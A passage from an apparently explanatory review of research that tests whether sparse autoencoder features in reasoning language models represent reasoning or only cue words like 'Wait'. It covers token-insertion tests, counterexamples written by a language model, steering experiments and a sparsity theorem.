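Ma and colleagues' main result is that 45 to 90 percent of candidate features respond to a few inserted tokens. That range covers the first three rows and includes weak responses. Strong responses were rare in the Gemma-2 models. They tried two other ranking methods only on Gemma-3-4B, where 95 and 96 percent of features responded.

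They also report that in one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the insertions raised activation to about the level of real reasoning, which is true of the mean (550 after insertion, 558 on reasoning text) but not the median (69 and 144). For a typical passage, the inserted tokens therefore reproduced less than half of the activation.

A more basic problem is that the insertion test can't distinguish a transition feature for a word from one for the move that the word usually introduces. A decoder processes "Wait" without access to the text that follows, so a feature for "the text is about to reconsider something" should fire whether the word begins a real reconsideration or an experimenter has inserted it into an article about gardening. In the same layer of Gemma-3-12B, putting the tokens at the front was the best method for about 70 percent of features, and in that position there is no earlier text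 to show that the tokens are out of place. The test does show that words are enough to activate many of these features.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Some features didn't respond to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each configuration and had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, try to show that they didn't represent reasoning. Gemini saw the tokens and passages that activated a feature and proposed what the feature might detect. It then wrote two kinds of text:

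- Non-reasoning text with the proposed pattern, which counted as a counterexample if the feature reached more than half of its highest strength on reasoning text.
- Rewordings of the reasoning that had activated the feature, which counted if the feature stayed below 5 percent of that strength.

Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and then gave a verdict. In the main experiments it judged 248 features and classified none as genuine, with high confidence in 236 cases. None of the features from the other models were classified as genuine either. The paper reports the number of rounds for only 153 features and doesn't explain the difference. Three of those features used all ten rounds, so Gemini may not have found three counterexamples of each kind for every feature.

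One feature in Gemma-3-4B fired on reasoning that begins with a purpose and then lists steps, as in "To answer this, I first need to". It also fired on directions for tourists visiting a ruined temple, which had the same pattern. Another feature responded to first-person planning, for both maths problems and physical tasks. Many others responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given".

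The counterexamples are good evidence that these features don't track reasoning independently of its wording. But some of the reworded texts change more than the wording. One turns a step-by-step account of how many stickers Jane has left into a short summary of the subtraction. The calculation is the same, but the writer no longer announces a plan and carries it out.

### Steering in the opposite direction

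Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with the three features that best separated maths reasoning from web text. They used the same strength as Galichin and colleagues, twice the feature's maximum, but found no improvement:

| Feature added | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 26.7 | 37.9 |
| 1053 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| 578 | 26.7 | 33.3 |

Their abstract describes the changes as minimal, which doesn't fit a fall from 37.9 to 13.6 percent. Guessing among four options would score 25 percent, so steering with the first two features probably disrupted the model's output generally. These results don't contradict those of Galichin and colleagues, who used a different model and different features.

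Ma and colleagues don't treat steering results as strong evidence either way. They point out that simple changes to the words a model writes can considerably improve scores on these benchmarks. A feature that only makes "wait" more likely could therefore improve accuracy by leading the model to check its work, even if the feature doesn't represent checking.

### Why sparsity might favour the cue

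Ma and colleagues' theorem, introduced earlier, may explain why SAEs would find features for cue words more easily than features for reasoning. The cue has one fixed direction, while the part that varies from text to text, of size $b$, is divided among $n = k-1$ other directions.

A typical strength in any one of those other directions is only $b/\sqrt{n}$. The $u$ in the theorem compares the SAE's threshold, $\lambda/2$, with that strength:

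$$u = \frac{\lambda/2}{b/\sqrt{n}}$$

The directions are at right angles to one another, so the SAE can set each strength separately. If the strengths follow a bell curve, the share $S$ of the varying part's squared length that survives is, on average,

$$S = 2\big[(1+u^2)(1-\Phi(u)) - u\,\varphi(u)\big]$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(u)$ is the area under it to the left of $u$. The theorem's bound on this share, given earlier, is simpler but higher. The table shows both for $\lambda = 0.5b$.

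| Other directions | $u$ | Strengths not set to zero (%) | Bound on the share recovered (%) | Exact average share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.0 | 32 | 48 | 15 |
| 36 | 1.5 | 13 | 17 | 4.6 |
| 64 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.24 |

With 16 directions, a typical strength equals the threshold, and about a third of the strengths survive in reduced form. With 100 directions, the threshold is 2.5 times a typical strength, so almost nothing survives. The cue loses the same small amount in every row. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. If such an SAE keeps five features and the varying part has 1,000 directions, it recovers at most 8.6 percent.

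The conclusion depends on the assumption that whatever accompanies the cue varies without any pattern. Real reasoning is probably more regular, because models repeatedly recheck sums or return to the question in similar ways. The SAE in the theorem also has only one direction per dimension. Galichin and colleagues' SAE had 65,536 directions for vectors of 4,096 numbers, so it had room to represent common combinations with separate features.

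### Later work

The only direct follow-up so far appears to be *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026), which reran the insertion test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It classified 46 of 100 features as token-driven, 12 as partially token-driven, 21 as weakly token-driven and 21 as not responding. Ma and colleagues' figures were 46, 12, 19 and 23. The rerun didn't reproduce the original effect sizes used to select candidate features, which the paper attributes to a difference in normalisation. Given the similar counts, the classification seems reliable for this model, but repeating the procedure can't show what it means for a feature to respond to inserted words.

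Features selected in other ways can also fire on function words. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) uses a reward signal to find features and describes one that fires on "think", "remember" and "must". It also fires on common function words, so the paper calls its interpretation of the feature suggestive and doesn't claim that the feature causes reasoning.

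### Reasoning or a discourse move?

Ma and colleagues' definition suits their question, but it excludes features that someone interested in discourse would want to find. A feature for "a purpose followed by ordered steps" should fire on directions to a temple and stop firing when a rewording removes the steps. This is correct behavior for a discourse feature, but it would disqualify the feature as a reasoning feature under their definition. The feature in Gemma-3-4B could detect this pattern, or it could detect a combination of "to", "first", "then" and "need". Gemini's counterexamples don't distinguish the two because they contain both the words and the pattern.

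The results from Ma and colleagues also concern single features. They say that information about reasoning may be distributed across many features, and that one feature may combine a cue with some aspect of reasoning. The short passages are another limit, because a model may write "wait" in response to an error several hundred tokens earlier, and a 64-token passage is unlikely to reveal that a feature depends on that error.

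"Wait" can introduce different kinds of reasoning steps, so it can help test whether a feature detects the word or the step. *Oops, Wait* (2026) locates the point in a solution where the probability of the answer jumps. It labels a "wait" before that point "rethink", as in "Wait, but actually", and one after it "recall", as in "Wait, but let me double-check". These labels depend only on position, so they don't show that the model treats the two differently. But a feature that detects the word should fire equally on both, while one that detects revision of an unfinished solution should fire mainly on "rethink".

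This comparison is possible at the word itself because the decoder has already processed the preceding solution and may have a likely answer. A feature that detects revision should also fire on "hold on" or "actually" in the same place, but not on "wait" in "wait for the water to boil". None of these studies reports this combination of tests.
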